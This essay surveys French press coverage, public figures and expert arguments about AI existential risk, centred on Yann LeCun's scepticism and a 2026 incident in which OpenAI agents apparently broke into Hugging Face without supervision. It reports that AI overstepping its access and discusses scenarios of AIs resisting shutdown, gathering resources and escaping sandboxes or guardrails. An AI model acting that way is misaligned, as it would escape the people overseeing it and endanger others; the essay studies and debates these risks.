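# The French public debate on AI risk: Yann LeCun, public figures, the press and opinion polls

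## How has the French press covered warnings that AI could destroy humanity?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. People who take this risk seriously mostly reason from the ideas of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task) and loss of control (people no longer being able to correct or stop an AI system). In the usual scenario, engineers build a system much more capable than themselves, it pursues aims that nobody intended, and people notice too late to switch it off.

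AI already causes more ordinary harms. Fraudsters use it to imitate voices, recruitment software treats some groups of applicants worse than others, and some employers use it to replace staff. These harms have identifiable victims, and regulators know roughly how to address them. There are no past cases of existential catastrophe to estimate a probability from, so the debate about it relies on scenarios, expert opinion and tests of current systems. French critics of the warnings often argue that attention to extinction takes attention away from other dangers.

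In France as elsewhere, warnings that AI could destroy humanity spread beyond specialists in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, when two American organisations published appeals within ten weeks of each other.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The earlier appeal, or pause letter, is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest large language model, a system that learns to predict text and can therefore hold a conversation or write a program. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories would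 write common safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to build nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. These questions appear in a single paragraph that mixes present worries with remote ones. Much of what the signatories wanted from governments, including new regulators, watermarks on synthetic content and liability for damage, would also appeal to people who have never thought about superintelligence. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

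The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, is a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories rank the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and say that reducing it "should be a global priority". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work on neural networks made current AI possible, head the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic appear soon after. They run the three laboratories that a pause would have affected most, but the statement was easy for them to sign because it commits nobody to a pause, a regulator or a deadline. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, tried to answer in advance the complaint that such warnings neglect other dangers. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and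 said that industry and governments had to address them as well as the threat to human existence.

A few people at French institutions signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, including Joseph Sifakis of Grenoble, who won the 2007 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Others were Simon Thorpe and J. Mark Cock, both research directors at the national research centre CNRS, and Franck Varenne, a philosopher at the University of Rouen. Nico Miailhe, founder of the think tank The Future Society, also signed. The evidence for the pause letter is weaker because it comes from a blog's copy of the list, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). That copy includes Sifakis and Miailhe, as well as Raja Chatila and Vincent Corruble of Sorbonne University, Colin de la Higuera of Nantes, Régis Sabbadin of the research institute Inrae in Toulouse, Pierre Boulet of Lille and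 Siméon Campos, founder of the organisation SaferAI. These signatures show that academic computer scientists in France were not uniformly sceptical, but they are too few to show how opinion divided.

### Coverage in 2023

The business daily Les Échos seems to have published the pause letter itself. A newsletter reposted the French text under the heading Les Echos' *Lettre ouverte des 1100 personnalités*, with the date 29 March (the year is given as 2022, an obvious slip). If the credit is right, the paper treated the letter respectfully, presenting it as the work of 1,100 notable people and leaving readers to judge whether it was true.

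Reporters covered the extinction statement as the same sort of news event. *Intelligence artificielle des experts sonnent l'alarme*, in Egypt's French-language paper Le Progrès Égyptien, opened with a "new alert" from "company heads and experts" and named Altman first. The paper kept quotation marks around "extinction". Readers learned who had given the warning, where the text had appeared and that Hinton was a founding father of the field, and the claim was presented to them on the authority of the people named.

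The Amsterdam technology site The Next Web offered a more suspicious reading the same day. *AI poses 'risk of extinction,' warn European tech luminaries* (2023) said cynics might note that many of those sounding the alarm were also resisting rules that could hurt their own businesses. The article named Hassabis, Hinton and a former president of Estonia as European signatories, but did not mention Sifakis, a Turing laureate working in Grenoble.

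On 27 June, Agence France-Presse (AFP), whose dispatches fill a good part of the French press, published a piece from Paris explaining the scenarios, available in English as Inquirer Technology's *Will AI really destroy humanity?* (2023). AFP wrote that the warnings were "coming from all angles" and asked how exactly machines were supposed to wipe out humanity. The first sub-heading, "Paperclips of doom", refers to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. The tone is amused, but AFP set out the reasoning from its starting point, that machines would surpass human abilities and then escape human control, and treated it as an argument readers could follow and test.

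The 2023 articles contain respect, curiosity and a little suspicion of lobbying, and none presents extinction as a scientific finding. Four articles are too few to show how French coverage as a whole divided. The sociologists Maxime Crépel and Dominique Cardon, of the Sciences Po médialab, published a study of press controversies over AI in the journal *Réseaux* in 2022, too early to cover either text. Its title contrasts robots with algorithms and prophecy with criticism, separating talk of what autonomous machines may become from complaints about what existing software does to people. Much of the French commentary of 2026 divides the same way.

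### September 2026

When the press returned to the subject, it had events to cover as well as texts. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, acting without human supervision, broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. Later that month, more than a thousand people in the industry, including Amodei, asked the US government to prepare a way to slow AI development. In August, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

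AFP introduced Coxon to French readers the next day, in a report that the Quebec news site Noovo Info published as *Elles «jouent avec nos vies»* (2026). He was a 27-year-old Briton who had spent three years working on pre-training, the stage at which models absorb huge quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards a superintelligence able to improve itself and gambling with everyone's lives. He thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere but its position was hopeless without state intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In his view, the company felt obliged to reach superintelligence first because it believed that nobody else would behave responsibly. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that about 100 million people saw his posts.

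The resignation was hard to dismiss because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger personally estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade at more than 10%. AFP quoted both this estimate and his view that current models pose a low risk.

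Amodei followed within days with an essay on "pacing" the frontier. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for cooperation between laboratories and between countries, and warned that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months.

The first French-language headlines repeated the warning with little change. On the technology site Aruco, Colinmaire (2026) used the headline *L'IA "pourrait nous tuer d'ici la fin de la décennie"* (AI "could kill us by the end of the decade"). Coxon had written that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could. The headline left out whose belief this was, which turned a report about opinion inside the laboratories into a forecast.

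Euronews presented the debate as a contest between two camps. Its article *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026), published on 14 September, reported that the industry's giants were asking for guardrails after the resignation and the break-ins. The next day, its *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026) listed the leading figures in each camp. The labels "alarmist" and "supporter" don't fit Bengio or Hassabis well, who have spent their careers building the technology and also signed the extinction statement. The framing was not especially French, since Euronews ran the 14 September article in a dozen other languages.

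AFP's survey of experts on 11 September, published by Noovo Info as *Technologies apocalyptiques* (2026), is the fullest attempt in French to describe the danger. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and a signatory of both 2023 texts, told the agency that an uncontrollable future AI that saw humans as an obstacle might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or might talk people into a nuclear war, for instance after hacking early-warning systems. It might also do something nobody has thought of, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, since "we are less intelligent than a superintelligent AI". Russell was not describing present systems, and he ranked misuse by humans, such as a terrorist attack, as the greatest risk for the next year or two. His answer is more measured than the headline ("could AI kill us all?"). The claim that a superior mind would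 find methods beyond our understanding may well be true, but no observation could count against it, a weakness AFP did not address. The pathogen and early-warning examples are better arguments, because biologists and generals can say how hard those things would be.

AFP's reporters also asked why the laboratories do not simply stop, a question that had hardly come up in June 2023. The agency's answer was that they are in a race. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had removed from its safety charter a promise to suspend development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious competitors would take over if it paused.

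### The October commentary

Three weeks later the tone had changed, and three pieces pushed back against the warnings in different ways. The trade-union magazine NVO published Clément Pouré's *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026) on 1 October. The technology site Numerama ran a piece from The Conversation, where academics write for the general public, on 3 October, and Libération published an interview with Michael I. Jordan the next day.

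Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) is the mildest of these articles. It tests five scenarios, including an AI that covers the planet with paperclip factories, biological weapons, a nuclear war triggered by an algorithm and a silent collapse of society. It suggests that the most credible danger may lie in unemployment, disinformation and division, which partly shifts the question away from extinction. Mass unemployment and poisonous politics would do a country serious harm, but they would be an existential threat only if the damage became irreversible.

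The most distinguished sceptic of the season was Jordan, a 70-year-old pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley who now works full-time in Paris at Inria, the national institute for research in digital science. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, opened by describing a "collective hysteria" over an "AIpocalypse", so the interviewer had shown his own leaning before Jordan spoke. Jordan would not call superintelligence absurd, but he did call it a science-fiction term. He considered it harmless as an occasional topic but "very, very harmful" for technology, and for young people in particular, once it dominates the discourse.

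Jordan spoke mostly about the people giving the warnings. Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain functions, can copy it in silicon and can pool what the copies learn, and he concludes that growth will be exponential. Jordan said that "none of the steps in this argument is credible", but did not explain why. He allowed that Bengio is "a little different", since Bengio does practical work on safety. He called the young staff who resign naive and often not really engineers, and said they already had their stock options. That description fits Coxon badly, because Coxon worked on pre-training, which is about as close to the engineering as a job at such a company gets.

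Cerf asked whether the Hugging Face break-in was "fear marketing" or a sign of something new in the models. Jordan answered that it was both, but above all bad engineering, because OpenAI had let its agents do anything and encouraged them. He said no chemical engineer would allow explosions just to see how bad things could get. The comparison is loose, because engineers do set off explosions on test sites, but the complaint is sound, and Coxon could have made it too. Anyone who thinks a leading laboratory runs dangerous experiments carelessly has accepted much of the case for outside control, whatever they think of superintelligence.

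Russell told French readers that the scenario deserves serious preparation, while Jordan told them it belongs in a novel. Both have taught computer science at Berkeley and deserve a hearing, so readers could not settle the question simply by deferring to the experts.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Much of this commentary questioned the motives behind the warnings. Pouré argued in NVO that belief in an all-powerful AI lets the technology giants steer democratic debate and influence the rules for their own sector. Benoit (2026), in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, for the independent site Blast, called the notion of existential risk deliberately vague. He argued that it attracts investors, because a product that might end the world must be powerful, that it gets company heads into the discussions where governments write the rules, and that it distracts people from energy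 consumption and threatened jobs. The argument is not limited to the French left. Two weeks before the NVO article, Lennard (2026) also described the warnings as a distraction in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, for the American magazine The Intercept, and gave data centres and military AI as the neglected harms.

Jordan suggested a motive that the others had not mentioned. He told Cerf that a listed company must explain itself to shareholders every quarter, and that a chief executive who has missed his targets could say he was busy saving humanity. He described the calls for a slowdown as "theater" from people who knew they would carry on regardless and wanted to control their own regulation.

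Some of the record supports him. Anthropic was preparing a very large stock-market listing when Coxon left, as AFP noted at the time. In February it had dropped its promise to pause on its own, and by late summer it was asking for a pause that everyone would have to join. One would expect this from a firm that wants credit for caution without giving anything up, but also from one that sincerely fears its competitors, which was Anthropic's own explanation. It is hard to tell from outside which is true. OpenAI gave up something, though not much, when it went two weeks without part of its training.

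Some of the people issuing warnings have nothing to sell, which counts against the charge that the warnings are marketing. Russell and Bengio are academics. Sifakis, Thorpe and Varenne work for French public institutions and gain nothing from Anthropic's share price. Coxon's own denial ("this is not a marketing stunt") proves little, but he made it while quitting and calling his employer irresponsible. Hubinger's reply is even harder to explain as publicity, since few companies preparing to list their shares would choose to have a senior scientist announce that there is no plan for controlling the product. People with a commercial interest in AI also disagree about the danger. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs, dismissed the idea in the words of a headline on the French site Developpez.com, *« L'idée que l'IA pourrait mettre fin à l'humanité est une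 absurdité totale »*. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because he has a commercial interest should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

Jordan answers the point about sincerity by saying that these young people live in a world where such talk is commonplace, and that they gather to discuss grand ideas as people once did in Parisian cafés. He has a point, because a company that recruits people who fear AI will have many worried staff, and their number is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A resignation also shows that someone believes what they say, but not that they are right. But Jordan's answer weakens the separate argument about marketing, because staff who have talked themselves into a fear are not faking it to please investors.

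In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published on the Indian site Newslaundry, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) conceded that the executives who back a slowdown may have self-serving reasons, but argued that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. Such motives are a good reason to give less weight to what Altman or Amodei says about extinction, but they have no bearing on whether an AI could make a pathogen or escape correction. Pouré seems to have seen that questioning motives was not enough, since he also wrote that research has tirelessly refuted the belief. That is a serious overstatement, because scientists disagree on the question, and two of the most eminent researchers in the field head the list of signatories of the extinction statement. A refutation would have to find the fault in the scenario itself, which Yann LeCun, the best-known of the French sceptics, has set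 out to do.

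## Why does Yann LeCun reject existential risk, and how strong is his case?

In the late 1980s, the French computer scientist Yann LeCun built the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising patterns in images that phone cameras and medical scanners still use. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, then left to pursue a different approach from the rest of the industry (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He is now executive chairman of AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, a Paris company.

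LeCun's company, AMI, gives him a commercial interest in one of his main claims, that large language models are a dead end. Smith (2025) reported fundraising talks that would value AMI at about $3.5 billion before its launch, and Brown University (2026) reported that it had raised more than $1 billion by April 2026. In a lecture at Brown, LeCun said the industry was counting on large language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". Investors who believe him have a reason to fund AMI. But he already held this opinion in 2023, when his employer, Meta, was building its own large language models, so it can't have come from AMI. He admitted in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from that year, that working at Meta coloured his views "to some extent".

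In June 2023 LeCun told the BBC, at a Meta event in Paris, that talk of an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous". He called the fear of AI taking over the world "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. A week later he defended that position in a debate in Toronto. The resolution was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). Bengio and Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who had led the campaign for the pause letter, argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against.

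Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk Debates (2023) put the share who changed their minds at 3%, while Global Nerdy reported a 4% gain for the sceptics. The sceptics won the debate because of that gain, though nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The shift was small and the audience had bought tickets to a debate, so the result is poor evidence about anything beyond the debate itself.

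The four speakers also disagreed about timing, which the vote did not measure. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, compared their positions in *Munk AI debate*. By his account, LeCun thought that human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, though not through large language models. Bengio and Tegmark gave about the same dates for superhuman AI. Mitchell expected nothing dangerous in the foreseeable future and thought that LeCun's own research programme would fail too. LeCun was therefore closer on timing to his opponents than to Mitchell, his partner, and his case depends on people being able to control the machines he hopes to build.

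### Large language models and the physical world

LeCun thinks a system trained to predict text misses most of what people know about the world, because they never write it down. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, as Dina reports, he said young children pick up more about reality by looking around than any chatbot can from reading the whole internet. He would rather build a world model, a system's internal representation of how the world behaves. A machine with a good one could take in its surroundings, imagine an action, predict the result and compare that with its goal. If the predicted result didn't meet the goal, it would imagine another action. It could work out that a cup would break if pushed off a table, without actually pushing it.

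LeCun told TIME that large language models had surprised him by working so well, but that they were an "off-ramp" from the highway towards truly intelligent machines. He was harsher at RAISE in 2026, calling them "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* linked this weakness to the absence of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

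In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open for 167 years. Alpöge described steering the model's work at first and later being left "in awe" of it (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the result as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. He said the atomic bomb was "a homework problem" compared with it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Elon Musk announced that superintelligence was already here.

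LeCun replied to Musk with sarcasm. He wrote on X that he had just learned we have superintelligence, but still no car that can drive itself everywhere, which a 17-year-old learns to do in about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots could not come close to what an eight-year-old does without training, and that it was better not to mention cats. The Telugu-language news site Andhrajyothy (2026) reports the exchange and adds that Musk had promised such cars for 2021. For French readers, Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, highlighted the phrase "une drôle de superintelligence" (an odd superintelligence).

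This is a fair answer to Musk, because proving one theorem, however famous, does not show that a machine outdoes people in nearly every intellectual task. But the proof weakens LeCun's older claims. In an interview recorded before the Munk Debate and published by The Hub, he said that existing systems could not reason or plan, and bet that "autoregressive" models, which write one word after another, would disappear within five years. The bet runs until 2028, but it looks poor now that such a model has helped a mathematician find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun could correctly reply that Anthropic trains Claude with much more than next-word prediction, but this suggests that engineers can get further by adding to these models than he expected.

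LeCun had already conceded a major exception. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that current AI only replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so a system that is strong only in those two fields could still help to build its successors, perhaps including the world models that LeCun says are missing. Wang was warning about this possibility when he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps building better AI.

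The Riemann proof does not show that LeCun is wrong about the physical world. Mathematics gives unusually clear feedback, because a proof either holds or fails, while feedback from physical tasks is much messier. The proof also does not establish existential risk, because it does not show whether Claude has aims of its own or could escape correction. But driving is an odd test of how dangerous a system is. Two of the scenarios Russell described to AFP, hacking early-warning systems and talking people into a nuclear war, need computers and conversation, so a machine that cannot drive could attempt either.

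If LeCun is right that large language models will never reach human level, the danger would come later and from a different approach, quite possibly his own work on world models. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected world models to take about a decade to mature, which is not long. Byrnes remarks that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the earth in 2123, nobody would question calling it an existential threat.

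### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

LeCun's second argument would apply to any kind of AI. He thinks Hinton wrongly assumes that a more intelligent entity will want to take over. He told TIME that the people who want to lead are mostly not the cleverest. In his view, the desire to dominate evolved in social species with hierarchies, such as baboons, chimpanzees and humans. Orangutans are intelligent but largely solitary, and they lack that desire. He concludes that engineers can build machines that are cleverer than people and content to serve them.

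LeCun is right that intelligence and ambition are different, and much popular writing about AI confuses them. But the more careful argument for existential risk does not assume that AI would be ambitious. A system that can plan may work out, for almost any goal, such as running a factory or curing a disease, that it will fail if someone switches it off and that more money, computing power and access would improve its chances. Resisting shutdown and gathering resources would then help it reach that goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same means.

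Hinton made this argument in September 2026, warning in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even without a bad actor. Tegmark told The Hub in 2023 that people have driven species extinct by cutting down rainforest to make money, with no hostility towards the animals that lived there. LeCun's orangutans fit this pattern, which is awkward for his argument. They threaten nobody, but they are critically endangered because humans, who are more intelligent, wanted their forest for other purposes.

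This reply also has limits, because it shows that power would be useful to a planning system but not that a particular system will seize it. Seizing power may never be worthwhile for a machine with a narrow task, little time and no outside access, and its designers can forbid it. LeCun says they will, so his argument about dominance is reassuring only if his argument about engineering is right.

### Safety as engineering

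LeCun told The Hub that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem". He argues that nobody can yet explain how to make a superintelligent machine safe because nobody has designed one, and he compares asking for an explanation now to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expects engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox (a computing environment that a program should not be able to leave) and increase their abilities step by step, rather than switch on a finished superintelligence all at once.

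LeCun also proposes a design in which engineers would hard-wire objectives into the system so that, "by construction", it could not produce an output that violated them. The system would use a world model to predict the result of each plan and reject any plan that crossed a guardrail. He thinks writing the guardrails is less difficult than people claim, because it resembles writing laws for people.

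LeCun's proposal is more specific than most reassurance about AI, and anyone worried about loss of control would welcome the gradual testing. But the guardrails might not hold, because the machine can reject only the harms that it predicts and that its designers have described correctly. Loopholes in human laws do limited damage because judges and lawmakers are about as clever as the people who exploit them, which would not be true against a superintelligence. Byrnes thinks that LeCun's design would fail outright and produce human-level AIs that pursue their own interests with "callous disregard for humanity", and he considers this the biggest single reason why he and LeCun disagree. LeCun conceded to The Hub that nobody had built his solution and that "we don't know if it works". Moments later he said he wasn't worried because he had a solution, which is much more confidence than an untested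 design justifies.

The aircraft comparison has a similar problem. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer pointing out that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that led to modern aviation safety. Engineers could study each crash and improve the next aircraft, but nobody would be left to learn from the failure if an AI caused human extinction.

Byrnes also noticed that LeCun was denying the risk partly because he expected engineers to deal with it. Similarly, an outside observer can call fires a minor problem in modern cities because they rarely spread. But the fire chief has to think about them constantly, which is partly why they stay minor.

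OpenAI's agents tested the sandbox half of the plan when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. LeCun discussed the case in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview that Fortune published on 1 October. He had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that many laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He may well be right about the cause, but in 2023 the sandbox was one of his reasons not to worry, and three years later one of the world's leading laboratories had failed to build a sound one. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint about cybersecurity that week, and gave it as a main reason why AI may cause "great harm to the world".

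LeCun also told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He meant this as reassurance, since it rules out a machine with a will of its own. But Hinton's scenario also begins with a machine doing what someone asked, in a way that nobody wanted.

LeCun has been less consistent about whether present systems are safe than about extinction. In 2023 he called large language models "intrinsically unsafe". At Davos in January 2026 he described agents built on them as "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). By October he was saying in Seoul that developers can fine-tune these models to avoid dangerous answers, and that with proper standards AI is safer to develop than a jet. The statements are compatible if he means that such systems are unreliable but too stupid to threaten humanity, and he did say in Seoul that current AI is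 not clever enough to control people. They are harder to reconcile with his 2023 claim that nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines because customers will not want them, since companies have built the agents he criticised at Davos.

He also expected people to stop developing AI if it turned out to be unsafe, as they had stopped work on nuclear-powered cars in the 1950s. Unlike the carmakers, though, AI laboratories fear that a rival could develop the technology first and gain something like control of the world economy.

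### Open models

When Meta began giving its models away in 2023, a Stanford researcher compared this to leaving "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store". LeCun answered that anyone had been able to download such models for several years, and that the predicted surge in disinformation, cyberattacks and engineered pathogens had not happened. He said the printing press had also helped liars, but society had gained far more from it than it lost. He told The Hub that good people are more numerous and better funded than bad ones, so they will have the more powerful AI. As an example, he said Facebook's automatic detection of hate speech had risen from about 25% to 95% in five years.

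The best argument for openness is that if a few companies own the strongest systems, everyone else depends on their judgement, and outside researchers cannot check their safety claims. LeCun complained at Davos that corporate secrecy was stifling open research. This argument should persuade people who distrust Altman or Amodei, whatever they think of extinction risk.

LeCun's case is less convincing on misuse. The models of 2023 caused no catastrophe, but this is weak evidence about much stronger ones, and a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Tegmark pointed out that some people already try to kill as many others as they can and would ask a superintelligent AI to help. Having more people and money may not be enough to stop them, because defenders have to block every attack. Byrnes adds that good people can't rely on powerful, well-behaved AI for protection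 until somebody knows how to make it well behaved. Here too, LeCun relies on his untested design.

### Motives and frightened teenagers

LeCun has recently said more about the people giving the warnings. In May 2026 he told an audience not to listen to chief executives, who have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Fortune (2026) also reports him saying that a small proportion of high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will take their jobs and cause human extinction.

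LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", and explained that he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that strongly emphasises the risks of AI. He called the movement "super toxic" and said that its followers in the laboratories suffer from "paranoia". He called Amodei "completely deluded" and, later in the conversation, "crazy". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports a family tie behind part of this criticism: Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which has funded effective altruist causes. Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

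These charges don't fit together very well. In May LeCun said the executives were exaggerating to sell their products, but in October he called their talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right about that, commercial interest is a poor explanation for the talk, and he has to argue that the executives are deluded. His worry about young people deserves more attention. Frightening a teenager about the end of the world does real harm, and anyone who does it should have good grounds. But the harm doesn't show that the warning is false, and whether the grounds are good depends on the earlier arguments.

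LeCun's tone has hardened since 2023, but his conclusion about extinction has not changed. He was already rude about the warnings in 2023, when TIME quoted him comparing those who believed them to an "apocalyptic cult". But he spoke of Hinton as an old friend who had gone through "some sort of epiphany" about the speed of progress, and he could say exactly where they disagreed.

### His influence in France

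French audiences have had many chances to hear LeCun. He spoke at École polytechnique in February 2025 and that winter at aiPulse, where, according to French Tech Journal, he called Silicon Valley "completely hypnotized by generative models" and predicted that the next revolution would happen in Europe. This forecast is very attractive to a French minister or investor because it makes the American lead look temporary and comes from a Turing laureate with a company in Paris.

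French media also turn to LeCun when they want a sceptic. Developpez.com relayed the Fortune interview under the headline *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, and its summary contrasted his "engineering optimism" with Amodei's "alarmist" caution. After the Riemann proof, the Zoom Tech podcast episode *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* presented him as the opposing voice to Musk and Wang.

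In September 2023 the government appointed LeCun to its Commission on artificial intelligence, led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot. Other members included Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and the engineer Luc Julia, also a sceptic. In its March 2024 report, the Commission warned against both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism about AI, and asked for heavy public investment. A counter-report backed by 14 experts and five organisations objected that the Commission had given too little weight to extreme risks.

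The Commission's tone fits LeCun's views, but this does not show that he set it. He was one of fifteen members, and several of the others had their own reasons to want investment and to dislike talk of catastrophe. French governments had been courting the AI industry since at least 2018, long before extinction became a public issue. Ministers may simply have found that LeCun, an eminent scientist, agreed with what they already wanted to do.

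## What do other French public figures and groups say?

Luc Julia, who sat with LeCun on the government's AI Commission, is more dismissive of AI risk than LeCun. LeCun expects machines to match people one day and trusts engineers to control them, while Julia treats such machines as a Hollywood fantasy. Few other public figures in France go that far. The rest disagree mostly about what to worry about first: lost careers, software that nobody can supervise, the power of the technology companies, the decline of human judgement, or extinction.

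### Luc Julia: exaggerated promises

Luc Julia is an engineer who directed Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and later worked for Samsung and Renault, according to his Infoshare speaker biography, *Luc Julia*. In *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist", 2019), he blamed the public's confusion on a "huge misunderstanding" dating from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. He told the news site ActuIA that he preferred the term "augmented intelligence".

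Julia means that AI is a collection of separate tools, each with its own job. A chess program beats every human player and a calculator beats every accountant, but neither can do the other's work and neither wants anything. He often compares AI to a hammer, which can drive a nail or break a skull depending on who uses it. In his view, no number of such tools will ever add up to a machine that could take over.

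In the abstract of his conference talk *There is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, Julia accused "a few charlatans" of making people believe that machines could seize power. He feared that their promises might lead people to give up on AI research altogether. This nearly happened in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when funders lost patience with AI after researchers had promised too much.

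The toolbox comparison fits the newest AI systems poorly because they are not specialised. Jean Ponce, a computer scientist at the École normale supérieure who has worked with LeCun, made this point on 2 April 2026 to Opecst, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology. According to the minutes, Opecst's *Où va l’IA* (2026), he said that one of the revolutions of contemporary AI is that a single model can do unrelated tasks, much as a person can. Companies also give AI agents a goal and let them choose the steps. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, someone was using them but was not directing their actions.

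The Senate's economic affairs committee heard Julia on 18 June 2025. The meeting notice, the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), called him the designer of Siri and the scientific director of Renault. "Designer" overstates his role, since Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber founded the company that made Siri, which Apple acquired in 2010. Julia had, however, worked with Cheyer on an earlier assistant in the 1990s.

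That September the philosopher Thibaut Giraud, who runs the YouTube channel Monsieur Phi, criticized the testimony in a long video and accused Julia of getting basic facts about language models wrong. Julia often says, for instance, that ChatGPT is right only 64% of the time, according to researchers in Hong Kong. Yejin Bang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology did report a figure of 63.41% in early 2023, but it was ChatGPT's average score across ten categories of reasoning test and doesn't measure how often it answers ordinary questions correctly. They also tested a very early version, which OpenAI had replaced several times before Julia spoke to the senators.

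Julia's forecasts are also too sweeping. Colombain (2019), in *Luc Julia : "L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas et la voiture autonome n'existera jamais"*, reported his prediction that the self-driving car would never exist. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities. Julia could reply that he meant a car able to drive anywhere in any conditions, which nobody has built yet. That is a defensible claim about the present, but it doesn't support the prediction that such a car will never exist.

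According to the management site Thinkers50, Julia's 2026 book *The AI Illusion* again contrasts what AI can do with what its promoters say, and also covers the environmental harm it causes.

Giraud and Julia disagree about more than numbers. Giraud's 2025 book on large language models, *La Parole aux machines*, opens with the claim that humans "have lost the monopoly on language". In *Robots parleurs*, a review of the book, Anselin (2026) explains that these systems seem to build an internal representation of what they are talking about, and do not repeat fragments of text at random. If so, Julia cannot argue that they are harmless because they understand nothing. But Giraud's point does not show that they are dangerous either, since a system can represent the world well without wanting to change it.

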